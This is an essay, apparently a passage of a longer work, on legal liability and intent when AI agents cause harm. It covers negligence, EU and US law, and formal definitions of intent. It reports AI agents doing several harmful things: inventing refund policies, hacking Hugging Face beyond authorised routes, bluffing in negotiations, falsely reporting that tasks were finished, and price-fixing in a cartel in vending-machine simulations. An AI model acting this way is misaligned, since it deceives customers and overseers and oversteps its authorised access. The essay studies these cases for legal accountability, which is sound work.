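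Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Conway's distinction should still help people harmed by an agent's actions, such as turning off the heating, because the damage comes from what the software did and not from an idea that somebody read.

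### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Courts do not usually require a company to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen, as long as it could have foreseen that kind of harm. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. The workers could not have predicted an explosion, but they could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and the House of Lords held that this was enough to establish liability. By the same reasoning, the heating company did not have to foresee that its agent would read a calendar and turn off the heating, only that an agent told to save gas might leave a house too cold.

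The objection is that almost any accident is foreseeable if a judge describes it broadly enough. The description "an agent pursues its target in a harmful way" covers the burst pipes, the false refund policy and the break-in at Hugging Face, and every developer foresees that such harm will happen. If judges used that description, negligence would come close to strict liability.

Judges can also describe accidents narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals. A minute or two later, an unforeseen chemical reaction made the liquid erupt, burning a man standing nearby. A splash was arguably foreseeable and would have caused similar burns, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the man lost his case.

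The objection is only partly right, because a claimant who proves that the harm was foreseeable must still identify a precaution that the company should have taken. The infant injured by the Law Commission's cleaning robot recovers nothing for this reason. Negligence becomes strict liability in practice only if courts also infer carelessness from the accident itself. American courts sometimes similarly infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally happens only if something is wrong with it.

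Each published incident also makes it harder for a company to claim that it could not have foreseen the next one. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agent hacked someone could say it didn't know agents could do that. This argument is strong in a negligence case but weak under the federal hacking statute, which Kajunju was discussing, because that offence requires intent.

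### Europe's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on that country's older law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

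The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to one of the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes. The heating company could therefore not avoid liability by proving that it had not expected the agent's behaviour.

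Claimants also get help with evidence. If they have a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

1. the company fails to disclose the evidence;
2. the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm;
3. an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

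Some cases are so complex that a defect, or its link to the damage, remains excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The court will then presume the defect or the link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The company also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is an objective test, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance if the information was accessible. The relevant period continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that hosts and updates its agent might lose the defence once researchers publish the problem. Countries can exclude the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive.

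It is less clear what a company must have been unable to discover. Developers know that agents sometimes pursue targets harmfully, but often can't tell in advance which agent will do so or how. The English High Court faced a similar problem in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under a law based on the old directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify infected bags. The judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag.

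If European courts follow that reasoning, a company that knows its agents' failure rate could not use the defence merely by showing that it could not predict the particular failure. It might still have the defence for a new kind of behaviour. The difficulty from *Hughes* and *Doughty* would then return, because a judge would have to decide how broadly to describe the defect.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of personal files and similar data. The customers who lost their refunds have no claim under it, nor does Hugging Face. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The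 Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law governs fault-based claims.

### Where knowledge still matters

In most American states, a claimant who argues that a manufacturer failed to warn of a risk must show that it knew or should have known of the risk, because a company cannot warn about something nobody could have known. The heating company might have warned that its agent could turn off the heating in an empty house. But courts usually expect a manufacturer to remove a danger if it reasonably can, and a warning is a poor substitute when people buy an agent so that they don't have to watch it.

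Many states also require a company to warn existing customers about dangers it learns of after the sale, if a reasonable seller would do so. A kettle manufacturer may not know who bought its kettles, but the provider of an online agent can message every user or change the agent overnight. The provider would therefore have little excuse for doing nothing after learning of the first burst pipe.

Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which American juries can award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved in the conduct or have approved it. The English approach to corporate crime similarly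 depends on finding a guilty senior person.

Evidence that managers knew of a danger can expose a company to punitive damages, as happened with the Ford Pinto. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide, but a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages over a different Pinto fire. The trial judge reduced the award to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). There was evidence that managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and decided against inexpensive fixes. An AI company's test results could also be used as evidence of what its managers knew. If executives at the heating company had read a report about freezing houses and launched anyway to meet a deadline, the homeowner could ask a jury for punitive damages.

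### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a version of that argument when it called its chatbot a separate entity. But the law does not create strict liability. According to the website Humanoid Liability, defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the claimant was partly at fault, or that they used ordinary care.

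AB 316 therefore changes less than it first appears to. The heating company can't defend itself by arguing that its agent acted on its own, but it can use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The law is most useful against a company whose only defense is the agent's independence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, also does not have to prove intent in an ordinary deception case. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The retailer whose agent invented a refund policy would probably have engaged in deception under this test, even if its staff were honest. So would a company that advertised that its agent never spends money without permission, if the agent then spent money without permission.

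Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that the FTC's powers and state tort law could both make AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Others said the FTC could treat hacking by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive practice and fine the developers.

The FTC would have difficulty fining the retailer for a first offence, however. It can generally seek fines only when a company breaks an existing rule or order, and for a rule it must show that the company knew, or should have known, about the violation. If no specific rule applies, the agency can usually recover money for consumers only by showing that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Without such proof, the FTC can order the retailer to stop but may not be able to make it pay.

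ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026) summarises a joint paper by the UK's data protection, financial, communications and competition regulators. The regulators emphasise that an organisation deploying an agent remains legally responsible for compliance, however autonomous the agent is. They also describe a "many hands problem", in which a model provider, a system provider and a deployer each control part of what an agent does. The joint paper is meant to encourage discussion and is not a statement of policy. It does not change the state of mind that each offence requires.

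### Three proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on how careful companies have to be, or on whether the developer or the deployer should pay. Members of Congress have proposed three quite different answers:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | What would have to be proved |
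|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Careless design or warnings, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect regardless of care |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026 | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Recklessness or, in one account of the developer's liability, a lack of reasonable safeguards |
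| CLAIM Act, released as a draft in October 2026 | Developers | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |

None of these is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, is closest to ordinary product liability. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising behaviour was not part of the design. A design claim still requires a foreseeable risk and, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a reasonable alternative design. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill doesn't define "manifestly unreasonable". A warning claim requires that the developer knew of the risk or could reasonably have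 foreseen it.

Under a separate claim in the AI LEAD Act, a developer is strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill requires an alternative design for careless-design claims but does not clearly require one for this claim. If courts don't require one, the homeowner could recover without proposing a better heating agent. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, although the bill provides for this inference only in careless-design claims.

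Unlike the European directive, the bill covers financial and reputational harm, so the customers who lost refunds could sue. Their claim would mostly be against the developer. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and telling a customer-service agent to cut refund costs is probably neither. If the developer was also a defendant and could pay, the court would have to dismiss the retailer unless the retailer had built the agent. The developer would then be responsible for harm caused by an instruction it never saw. The customers might still sue the retailer under state law, which the bill mostly leaves in place.

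The sponsors' argument, in a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, is that liability gives developers a reason to make products safe without prescribing how. (Whether it gives them the right reasons depends on the economics of strict liability and negligence.)

Hawley's second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, responds to hacking incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The existing statute has a provision on recklessly causing damage, and Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests that running a capable model with its safeguards off could be reckless in this sense. But that provision also requires intentional access without authorisation, so it does not solve the problem that nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

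Accounts of the new bill differ on what would make a developer liable. According to Roll Call, Hawley said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The most detailed account, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a lower standard for developers. They would face criminal and civil liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. It is also unclear whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports only that they plan to.

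The difference could decide a case like OpenAI's. If the bill requires recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove that people at OpenAI were aware of the risk of a break-in. Under the other version, OpenAI's knowledge of its agents' abilities would be easy to prove, because it was testing them for hacking, and the trial would be about whether the sandbox and monitoring were reasonable safeguards. A developer could therefore commit a crime through carelessness, which is unusual for an offence as serious as hacking and hard to justify if employees could go to prison. This standard seems much more reasonable for civil claims.

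The draft CLAIM Act goes furthest on civil liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The Trump America AI Act, a Republican discussion draft, would instead impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Liability would therefore still depend largely on what a company could have foreseen.

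Ohm's recommendation to the senators falls between these two drafts. LaCasse reports that Ohm favours strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI leads to serious physical injury or death. If an agent crashed a hospital's computers and a patient was seriously injured as a result, the patient would not have to prove that anyone had been careless, but the hospital presumably would if it sued for lost income.

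## Could a court treat the AI agent itself as knowing or intending something?

Unlike product liability, offences such as fraud, spoofing and hacking require a particular state of mind. When an AI agent commits the act, there may be no person who had that state of mind. A court could instead treat the agent itself as having the required knowledge or intent. Scholars disagree about whether courts should do this, partly because they mean different things by intent.

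### Risky agents or functional intent?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the premise that today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. They would therefore hold the people who design, maintain and use a program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a human wrongdoer would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely.

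Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a man charged over online threats had some understanding that his messages were threatening. Justice Kagan reasoned that fear of prosecution may otherwise keep people from saying things they are free to say. A program has no such freedom to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its makers the benefit of the rule. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, they would treat it like a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers were negligent. A user who prompts it for damaging claims about a public figure, without caring whether they are true, would have actual malice.

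The developer, not the program, pays any damages, and a developer that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that a listener's wish to hear a statement doesn't excuse a person who defames someone with actual malice. That is true of false statements, but the worry is that a nervous developer would block accurate ones too.

Despite their title, they would also let courts ascribe intentions to AI programs where necessary, by presuming that programs "intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions". Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, recounts that English judges applied a similar presumption to people in *DPP v Smith* (1961), treating a foreseeable result as intended if it was a natural consequence of the act. The rule did not last, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.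 Under the same presumption, every foreseeable error by a chatbot would count as a lie. That might be acceptable when a company only has to pay compensation, but it would be a poor basis for a criminal conviction.

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat some of an agent's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. They suggest five considerations: how much initiative the agent took, whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. A finding of intent would apply only to the area of law in question, so the same conduct could count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution. In criminal cases, Gervais and Nay would consider only the guilt of people, mainly for reckless deployment.

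Only the first two considerations help a court work out what the agent was aiming at. The fact that nobody can explain an agent's behaviour is a good reason to make the company bear the burden of explaining it, but it does not suggest that a particular trade or message had a purpose. Using an agent in a hospital makes its mistakes more serious, but it does not make them deliberate. Much of the list gives reasons to hold a company liable, and a court could adopt these without mentioning intent.

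In many contract and consumer disputes, a court needs neither theory. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, expects judges to interpret an AI system's words as a reasonable person would, just as they do with people's words. Air Canada, for example, had to pay for its chatbot's answer without anyone asking what the chatbot had meant.

### Using the agent as evidence about people

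*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI agent to learn about the humans behind it. Courts would treat the goal built into the system as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of what its makers could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were.

In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches subordinate agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and the developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang would look for a reward that favoured copying protected work, which would be direct evidence that the developer intended infringement. They would also look for a log in which the system had predicted that copying from protected sites was the quickest way to complete the task, because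 the developer could then hardly call the copying unforeseeable.

This approach should work well when developers have built an unlawful goal into the agent. In most of the difficult cases, though, the goal is something lawful, such as profit or lower refund costs. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a broad goal such as maximising user engagement "at all costs" would suggest recklessness or negligence more than intent. Their approach therefore strengthens a case against a careless developer, but it doesn't establish intent where no person had any.

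An agent may also pursue a different goal from the one its developers built in. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A court that looked only at the reward would wrongly conclude that the agent was trying to collect the coin.

### Would the agent still place the decoy order?

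Some computer and cognitive scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to test for it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines it roughly as follows. An agent that performs an act intends an outcome if it would not have performed the act had the act made no difference to that outcome. The definition assumes that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values it places on each possible result, weighted by probability.

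Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this into a comparison between actions. An agent intends to cause outcome *o* by doing *a* if guaranteeing *o* would make some other action, *b*, just as good for the agent. Let U(*a*) be the expected utility of *a*, and U(*b*; *o*) the expected utility of *b* when *o* will happen anyway. In simplified form, the agent intends *o* if:

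U(*b*) < U(*a*) ≤ U(*b*; *o*)

The first half means that *a* was the better choice. The second half means that *a* stops being better once *o* is certain, so *o* was the reason for choosing *a*.

Suppose a trading agent wants to buy 5,000 bushels of corn. It places a large sell order as a decoy, which pushes the price down by five cents and saves it $250. Another trader might fill the decoy, and that risk costs the agent $40 on average, so placing the decoy leaves it $210 better off than buying without one. If the price were certain to fall by five cents anyway, the agent would save the full $250 without the decoy. It would then have no reason to place one, so on this test it intended the price to fall.

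A pension fund that sells a large holding also pushes the price down. It would sell even if the fall were guaranteed, because it needs the cash to pay pensions. The fall is a side effect that the fund does not intend.

The simple test can fail when an agent has two reasons for acting. Suppose the exchange also pays a $60 rebate for posting large orders, making the decoy worth $270. If the fall is guaranteed, buying without the decoy is worth only $250, so the agent no longer seems to have intended the fall. A firm could exploit this by giving its agent a small extra reason to place each decoy. Ward and colleagues solve the problem by guaranteeing several outcomes together, as long as every one of them is needed. If both the fall and the rebate are guaranteed, buying without the decoy is worth $310, which is more than $270, so the agent intended both.

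Ward and colleagues also correct a problem in the older theory by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best one possible under the agent's plan. They imagine an app that shows addictive videos to keep people watching. Its best possible result is a user who falls asleep with the app running, though the app can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the older definition, the app intends a user's viewing only if the user is asleep, and doesn't intend the viewing that its videos cause. Under the newer definition, it intends the viewing that its videos cause, but not the viewing that happens because a user fell asleep.

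Nobody can read a language model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a version of their definition that needs only behaviour. An experimenter fixes the outcome *o* and observes whether the agent acts differently. Let B be the agent's behaviour in its normal environment and B(*o*) its behaviour when *o* is fixed. The agent intended *o* if B ≠ B(*o*). This version also excludes any outcome that makes no difference. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always finds the best action and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real models meet those conditions only roughly.

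Their trials with GPT-4 show the method's promise and a weakness. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural test, GPT-4 had therefore intended to get the user an ambulance, which seems right.

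In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Telling a trading agent that the price is certain to fall could likewise change more than its reason for placing a decoy.

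### Results that nobody wanted but everyone expected

Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent. They give the example of a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car. Under their definition, he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if something else were about to destroy it. An English jury could still find that he intended the damage, because he knew it was virtually certain.

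Ashton offers a definition of this oblique intent. Suppose an agent does *a* in order to achieve *y*. It obliquely intends a side effect *x* if, by its own estimate, either of these is true:

P(*x* given *a*) ≈ 1, or P(*x* given *a* and *y*) ≈ 1

The second condition deals with someone who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane to claim insurance. If the bomb has a one in ten chance of exploding, the passengers' deaths are far from certain when the person plants it. But they are practically certain if the plan works, so the person obliquely intends them.

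Ashton's definition of direct intent is less convincing. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, foresaw that its act could cause it, and aimed at it. If the agent had no explicit aim, the last condition is met when another available action was less likely to cause the result. The pension fund would therefore intend the price to fall when it sells its shares, because keeping them would have been less likely to lower the price. Ashton argues that courts reason this way when they infer aims from conduct, but accepts that a self-driving car designed to avoid harm on this basis might never drive.

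The choice of definition could decide a case. If oblique intent were enough for market manipulation, a fund would be guilty whenever it sold a holding that it knew was large enough to move the price. The American offence of spoofing depends on an intent to cancel orders, so a prosecutor would have to show more than that the agent intended the price to fall. One way to show an intent to cancel would be to test whether the agent still placed its large orders when it could not cancel them.

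### What would it mean for an agent to know something?

According to Ashton's summary, the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch suggest that an AI system knows a fact if it treats the fact as practically certain. This corresponds to the *Model Penal Code*'s standard for knowing that a result will follow. But the test is hard to apply to language models, which were trained on so much text that they contain information about almost everything.

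A more useful account would require the agent to hold the information, to be able to retrieve it during the task, and to act on it. The refund agent's model, for example, was almost certainly trained on text stating that a shop must refund a faulty kettle, so the agent holds that information. If it answers correctly when someone asks about the rule, it can also retrieve it. To find out whether it acts on the rule, an investigator could give a copy of the agent the same job in an imaginary country where shops owe nothing for faulty goods. If the original pays customers who threaten to sue but the copy turns the same customers away, the legal rule is affecting what the agent does. A court could then fairly say that the agent knew the shop owed the money.

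The last requirement is stricter than the law's standard for people, since a clerk who knows the rule and ignores it still knows it. The test would also miss an agent's knowledge of the law if the agent would deny every refund whatever the law was. But without some such requirement, an agent would count as knowing nearly everything in its training data, just as a company would count as knowing everything in its databases on a broad reading of Diamantis's theory.

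Mukherjee and Chang's idea of "embedded knowledge" raises a similar problem. They argue that a developer who trains a model on documents about a risk can't later claim ignorance of that risk, but they leave courts to work out the limits. Most large models have learned from text about copyright, privacy and fraud, so without strict limits their developers would have constructive knowledge of almost every way to break the law. A logged warning about the particular act is much better evidence of knowledge than the training data.

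An agent can also be unsure, as when the copper-buying agent logged a price as "probably" an error and so did not treat the error as practically certain. A human buyer who thought the price was probably an error could count as knowing it was one under the Code's looser rule, but under *Global-Tech* only if the buyer had also avoided finding out.

### Does persistence show an intent to break the law?

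Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether agents behave in ways that lead courts to infer intent in people. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system despite failures that varied randomly in order and severity. Software it needed was missing, it lacked permission to use certain files, another program was using the network port, or its settings became corrupted halfway through.

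In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. It rarely repeated a failed command and usually tried another method, sometimes a new programming language. It sometimes gave up, but when it did, it cited the obstacles and did not substitute an easier task. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together. Gervais and Nay think this was because small fixes were then useless and the agent had to start again with a different design.

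In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep costs low and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. They reached agreement every time, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. They also invented budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff.

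The evidence has some weaknesses. Gervais and Nay give no completion percentages and don't name the model they tested. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation of the results with little human direction. Still, few people who use coding agents in 2026 would be surprised that they persist.

Persistence is good evidence that the agent intended to finish the task its user had set, but little evidence that it intended to break the law, because building a web server is legal. When a burglar tries the door, then a window, then the skylight, jurors infer that he meant to get in because every attempt had that aim. The refund agent keeps trying to lower costs, which it could also do honestly.

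However, a prosecutor would not have to show that an agent wanted to break the law. Ignorance of the law is usually no defence, and people directly intend the means they use as well as the end they want. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his ultimate aim was good. If the refund agent deceives customers to cut costs, it intends the deception in the same sense.

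The behavioural test could help distinguish such a lie from an ordinary error. Suppose investigators run a copy of the agent with customers who already believe they have no right to a refund. If the agent stops mentioning the false policy, it was probably using the policy to create that belief. If it repeats the policy to everyone, including people who only ask about opening hours, it more likely got the policy wrong.

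To test whether an agent would break the law, researchers would have to block the lawful routes to a goal, leave an unlawful one open, and count how often the agent took it. The negotiation experiment comes closer to this than the server experiment, but human negotiators also bluff about their budgets, often without committing fraud.

Gervais and Nay make a stronger argument when they apply their results to people. A deployer who knows that agents look for ways around obstacles, and sometimes mislead people to reach their goals, can't easily dismiss a harmful workaround as a freak accident. If the deployer still uses an agent in a risky setting without safeguards, this knowledge helps prove recklessness.

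Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring whole systems. Evaluators would give an agent 0 to 4 points each for purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, commitment over time and coherence, and average the scores. A hypothetical agent that drafts contracts scores about 3, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels, so a lawyer might have to approve its key clauses. Developers could lower the score by limiting an agent's memory or how far ahead it plans.

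Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the scale and that a system might behave differently during the evaluation. The scale might still help a company decide how closely to supervise an agent. It would be much less useful at a trial, because a court has to decide whether the agent intended a particular act, and an agent can make an innocent mistake or place a decoy order whatever its score.

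### Punishing the agent, or making it a legal person

If an agent can intend a crime, a court might in principle punish it. Abbott and Sarch considered this in a 2020 book chapter on what they call hard AI crimes, in which a system learns for itself to do something that would be criminal if a person did it. According to Ashton, they regard people as culpable when their behaviour shows too little regard for interests that the law protects. An AI system might show such disregard if it had goals, gathered information, formed strategies, was aware of its legal obligations and broke them anyway. Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decided against punishing AI, because it would require radical changes to the law. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law for people and wider civil liability.

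That conclusion seems right, because it is hard to see what punishing an agent would achieve. A court could order a company to delete an agent, but the company could start another copy. The company would also pay any fine. A developer could train its agents to avoid whatever courts punish, but then the punishment would have deterred the developer rather than the agent.

Swiss prosecutors once faced a simple version of this problem. Artists had programmed the Random Darknet Shopper to buy things at random from illegal online markets for an exhibition, and it bought ecstasy tablets. According to Ashton, the prosecutor considered charges but dropped them once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs. The program chose at random, so it had no aim of buying drugs. A prosecutor would have done better to ask what the artists expected when they sent it to such a market.

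Legal personhood would go further than punishment, since an agent could then own property and be a defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission did not adopt the idea. Others have proposed treating an advanced AI system like a limited company. The system would have to carry insurance, and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct.

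Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman arrangement that worked partly like this. Slaves were not legal persons, but a master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium*. If a deal went wrong, the master owed no more than the value of the fund, unless he had ordered the deal himself, in which case he owed the full debt. A modern company could similarly set aside $1 million to cover harm caused by its agent. Victims could then claim from that fund without proving that any employee was at fault.

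The objection is that the company would have an incentive to keep the fund small. If the fund held $1 million and the agent caused $20 million of damage, the victims would lose $19 million unless they could still sue the company. Mukherjee and Chang, who reject personhood, quote a warning from Joanna Bryson, Diamantis and Thomas Grant that personhood could create a "legal black hole" for human responsibility. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund instead. Either could pay victims without creating a new defendant that the company could use to avoid liability.

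### Who would answer for the agent's intent?

Suppose a court accepts that the trading agent intended to push down the price of corn. The fund that deployed it had asked only for profit, and the developer had trained a general-purpose model. Neither of them intended to lower the price, so the court still has no defendant who had the intention it found.

The ordinary rules about helping with crimes do not solve this. A person who deliberately uses a program to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had used any other tool, but nobody at the fund did that. Ashton explains that an accomplice's guilt normally depends on someone else having committed the crime, and an AI agent can't commit one because it is not a legal person. Personhood would remove that obstacle, but the fund's staff still would not be accomplices because they did not want anyone to manipulate the market.

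Without a clear rule, blame may fall on the person closest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been distracted, but had not designed the car or the testing programme. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a diagram of every person, company and AI system involved, and trace what each contributed to the harm. This could prevent a court from overlooking the developer, but the court would still need a rule for deciding which contributions create liability.

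Gervais and Nay would use existing rules on employers and agents as a model and attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it. The trading agent would have intended the same price fall whoever was held liable. A legislature or court could hold the fund liable, because it set the goal and kept the profit. It could instead hold the developer liable, because training produced the strategy and only the developer can change the model for every customer. It could also hold both liable and divide the cost between them.

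## What evidence would show what an AI agent knew or aimed at?

A court that accepted a definition of intent for AI agents, such as Ward and colleagues' definition, would still need evidence that a particular agent met it. In *Coscia*, a programmer could explain what the large orders were for. With an AI agent, investigators would have to rely on its instructions, records of its actions, the text it wrote while working, and tests on copies of it.

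### Instructions and action logs

Instructions, which include what the user typed and the system prompt (the standing text a deployer gives a model before any task), are mainly evidence about people. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told each agent to monitor staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages suggested that the executive had badly hurt an employee who was about to report fraud. The executive then asked the agent to delete everything that employee had written that day. At a real company, that request would be strong evidence against the executive, whatever the agent understood.

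Lawful instructions prove much less about a deployer's intent. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 models on 159 scenarios from real American cases, each with an opportunity to mislead someone but no instruction to do so. The models committed fraud less often when prompted to obey the law and more often when prompted to maximise profit. An instruction to maximise profit can therefore show that a deployer made fraud more likely. This helps to prove carelessness, or recklessness if the deployer knew about the effect, but not intent.

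An agent's instructions also help resolve a disagreement about the hacking incidents of July 2026. One expert told Scientific American that calling an agent "rogue" when someone has asked it to hack can hide the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents had repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised. An investigator can compare the targets in the instructions with the systems the agent entered.

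That comparison requires action logs, which record the messages an agent sent, the files it opened and the payments it made. An agent's own report is a poor substitute. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, found that agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

### The vending-machine agents

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with Andon Labs, had 20 commercially available models run simulated vending-machine businesses for a year. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), the models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent started with $500 and a little stock, and its goal was to maximise profit. Nobody told the agents to break rules or forbade them to. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three competitors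 they could email.

Agents told customers that defects were normal product variation, invented company policies to avoid returns, and fixed prices. Three of them formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member caught another undercutting it. Some log entries read like confessions. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A summary of an Andon Labs talk by AI Engineer (2026) mentions a model weighing whether to withhold a $3.50 refund. Soltes called the misconduct deliberate and said the logs could sometimes be read as resembling mens rea.

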